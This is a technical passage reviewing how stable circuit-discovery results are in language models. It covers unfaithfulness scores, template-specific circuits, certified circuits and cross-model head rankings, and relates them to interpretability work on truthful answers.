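A circuit that works well on average can get a terrible score on a single prompt. Let $Q$ be the change in the output measure between the corrupted and clean prompts in the full model, and $Q_C$ the change when only the circuit responds to the clean prompt. Wu and colleagues measure unfaithfulness as

$$U = \left|1 - \frac{Q_C}{Q}\right|$$

On one agreement prompt in GPT-2 small, a circuit of 31 edges scored 0.267, where 0 is a perfect score. When the researchers allowed more edges, the score worsened to about 80.

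Most of these extreme scores come from dividing by a small $Q$. If $Q$ is 0.50 and $Q_C$ is 0.30, the absolute gap is 0.20 and $U$ is 0.4. If $Q$ is 0.01 and $Q_C$ is 0.21, the gap is the same, but $U$ is 20. Wu and colleagues confirmed that the highest scores usually come from prompts with a $Q$ near zero, while the absolute gap tends to be larger when $Q$ is large. They recommend summing $Q_C$ and $Q$ over all prompts before dividing, so that prompts with a tiny effect don't dominate the average.

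The same problem can arise when experiments on truthful answers report the share of an effect that a patch restores. If user pressure barely changes the probability of "Canberra", the share is a poor measure of the patched head's contribution. This kind of variation, unlike a wrong ranking, is mostly an artefact of the score.

### Whether different templates activate different circuits

Wu and colleagues also found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts and compared the circuits across templates. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges between groups. Circuits also differed between templates in Pythia-160M and on the other tasks. Wu and colleagues conclude that different templates activate different circuits, and that it may be impossible to find one circuit for a whole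 task because the number of possible templates is unlimited.

They also tested sparse models, which other researchers had trained so that most weights were zero. This kind of training tends to make circuits smaller, but it didn't make the circuits for different templates overlap more. On a task about closing quotation marks in code, the average overlap between templates was 0.31 in a sparse model and 0.37 in an ordinary model with similar performance.

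In their most striking example, Wu and colleagues took the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" and used it on "The teachers the parent", which calls for a singular verb such as "likes". The score is the probability of singular verbs minus that of plural verbs. The full model scored 0.120 and the prompt's own circuit scored 0.072, but the circuit from the other prompt scored −0.224. Wu and colleagues describe this circuit as pushing the model in the opposite direction from the one intended. The two circuits had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.126.

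This may overstate the result, because the borrowed circuit may have failed to transmit the information rather than reversed its effect. Everything outside the circuit keeps its activations from the corrupted prompt, "The teachers the parents", which calls for a plural verb. A circuit that transmitted nothing would therefore leave the score at its value for that prompt, which is presumably negative, though Wu and colleagues don't report it. In the other direction, the transfer mostly worked, with a score of 0.257 compared with 0.353 for the full model.

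### Different edges, same computation

Two circuits with different edges may still compute the same thing. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task. The model sees a sequence of unrelated words, then the start of the same sequence again, and has to supply the next word. They used four conditions that grouped words by how common they were in the training text, plus a fifth that mixed the groups. Taking three samples per condition in each of five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters) gave 75 circuits. They found the circuits with ACDC, which removes edges one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output by more than a threshold.

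The circuits looked somewhat specialised. In the largest model, the average similarity was 0.385 between circuits from the same band and 0.366 between circuits from different bands. Makou and colleagues then started with the edges common to all five conditions and added the edges unique to one. In the largest model, these additions raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 on the others, so 97% of the benefit transferred, compared with 81% in the smallest model. In the four larger models, edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

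Repeated sampling within a band gave a similar result. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits for a band, yet each circuit worked about as well on the other samples' test data as on its own. Makou and colleagues argue that the model has many interchangeable routes and that small differences in the data determine which ones ACDC keeps.

The test supports this conclusion only if it can detect real specialisation, so the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of the prompt determined whether the model should copy an answer from the prompt or recall one from a memorised table. Ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components in six of the models. In these models, circuits for different rules had a similarity of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for circuits from repeated samples of the same rule, and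 edges unique to one rule did not improve performance on the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms when they exist.

These results weaken the case for inferring different mechanisms from different edges, but they don't refute Wu and colleagues. Makou and colleagues varied how common the words were, not sentence structure. The edges also transferred well in their follow-up on subject-verb agreement, but that test kept one basic sentence pattern. A different structure could require a different computation. In "The book from the shelves", the verb should agree with the first noun, but in "The teachers the parent", the next verb should agree with the second. To settle the question, researchers would need to test circuits from each template on every other template, but Wu and colleagues report this for only one pair of prompts.

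These studies rank edges, while most experiments on truthful answers rank heads or neurons. Two circuits can include the same head but connect it differently. When Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection from the components in the common core, instead of only the selected edges, the core's accuracy rose by 0.22 to 0.85. A list of heads may therefore be more stable than a list of edges from the same model, but it would hide differences in how the model uses those heads.

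### What certified circuits guarantee

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, propose a way to select only components that would remain after small changes to the dataset. It works with any method of finding circuits:

1. Delete each prompt at random with probability $p_{\mathrm{del}}$, then find a circuit using the prompts that remain.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and record how often each component appears.
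3. Include a component if it appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs, exclude it if it is absent from more than $\tau$, and make no decision otherwise. The comparison allows for sampling error, and the final circuit omits undecided components.

An edit adds, removes or replaces one prompt. After $r$ edits, a random deletion removes every edited prompt with probability $p_{\mathrm{del}}^r$, and in those cases the edits make no difference. They can therefore lower a component's share of the runs by at most $1 - p_{\mathrm{del}}^r$. A share above $\tau$ stays above one half if $p_{\mathrm{del}}^r \ge 1.5 - \tau$, so the number of edits that the guarantee covers is

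$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\mathrm{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

With $p_{\mathrm{del}} = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, the formula gives one edit. Deleting 99% of the prompts raises this to 59, but each search uses only 1% of the data, so the dataset must be large.

Anani and colleagues state that a certified component's status stays the same after up to $r$ edits, with 99.9% confidence. The argument above supports a slightly weaker claim, that the majority won't flip. Suppose a component appears in 96% of runs with $p_{\mathrm{del}} = 0.6$. Adding a prompt that excludes the component whenever that prompt is present lowers the share to $0.6 \times 0.96 = 0.576$. This is still a majority, but it is below 0.95, so a second run of the whole procedure would leave the component undecided.

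In GPT-2 small, the certified circuits reproduced the correct answers as well as EAP-IG circuits did, with 58% fewer edges on IOI, 38% fewer on a harder version of IOI and 75% fewer on the year task. When the test prompts came from a different distribution, the certified circuit's accuracy on the harder IOI task was 91%, compared with 85% for the ordinary circuit.

For truthful answers, the guarantee would cover a few mislabelled or missing questions but not a change of wording, because rewording all 790 question pairs in the binary TruthfulQA would count as 790 edits. A stable component also may not respond to truth, since adding or removing a few questions won't exclude a neuron that responds to negation instead.

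### Rewording factual questions

Most of these experiments use grammar, name-tracking, copying or number tasks, so their overlap figures may not apply to factual questions. Méloux and colleagues also caution that instability may differ in less rule-like tasks.

Chen, Cao and colleagues tested rewording more directly in research on knowledge neurons, and found that different wordings of the same fact often lead to largely different neurons. Component rankings for truthfulness could be similarly unstable, but those neurons belong to single facts. A ranking based on hundreds of questions could be more stable because the peculiarities of each question partly cancel out. Many of the top heads for sycophancy also changed when the user only asked "Are you sure?", but that prompt changed the kind of pressure as well as the wording.

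Li and colleagues' ten runs on truth neurons varied only the order of the answers, so the spread across runs leaves out both $\sigma_T$ and $\sigma_Q$ from the standard-error formula. It is therefore still unknown how much the list of truth neurons would change with another instruction, and more reshuffling can't answer that.

To test this, a researcher could paraphrase each TruthfulQA question in several ways, spread the questions over several answer formats and rank the components separately for each format. The researcher could then resample whole formats, and whole groups of questions about the same misconception, and report how often each component reaches the top of the ranking. With only five formats, the estimate of $\sigma_T$ would be rough. The researcher could also ablate the top-ranked components from one format and measure the effect in the others. If ablating two different lists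 caused similar losses of truthfulness in every format, the components would be at least partly interchangeable. If ablating each list reduced truthfulness only in its own format, the result would support Wu and colleagues' reading.

### Stability across related models

A ranking might also carry over from one model to another. Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Stays in the Family*, compared a language model, Vicuna-7B, with LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT, two existing models made by training Vicuna to handle images. They gave each model a passage of text or an image as context, a question, and either a correct or a hallucinated answer. They then trained a probe on each attention head to tell the two kinds of answer apart, and used the probe's accuracy as the head's score.

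When Choi and colleagues used comparable data for related models, the scores correlated at 0.77 to 0.98, both in the Vicuna family and in a family based on Qwen2.5. With different datasets for Vicuna and its descendants, the correlations were about 0.51 to 0.64. Between Vicuna and Mistral-7B, an unrelated model, they were only 0.04 to 0.08. Choi and colleagues attribute the similarity within families to the weights, since the attention weights changed by about 0.03 on average from Vicuna to its descendants but differed by 1.01 between Vicuna and Mistral.

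The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so the fifth head in a layer of Vicuna has no particular reason to match the fifth head in the same layer of Mistral. Mistral could therefore have as many similar heads as Vicuna, in different positions, and the correlation would still be near zero. The result does mean that a list of head positions from one model is useless in an unrelated one.

The scores are also probe accuracies, not causal effects. Choi and colleagues tested them causally by amplifying high-scoring heads, with mixed results. On a test of classifying answers as factual or hallucinated, where guessing would give about 50%, Vicuna's accuracy went from 38.9% to 38.5% with its own scores and to 48.5% with scores from Llama 2, the model Vicuna was made from. On questions about which objects appear in an image, Vicuna's scores changed accuracy by less than one percentage point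 in both descendants, although they reduced the number of invented objects in image descriptions. The correlations are therefore better evidence that related models represent similar information in the same heads than that these heads cause truthful answers.

The heads also represent something different from factual truth. Choi and colleagues looked for heads that use the supplied context instead of recalling stored facts. If a passage states that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the answer faithful to the passage is "Sydney", but the true answer is "Canberra". A head that helps a model follow its context could therefore make the model more truthful when the context is accurate and less truthful when it is false.
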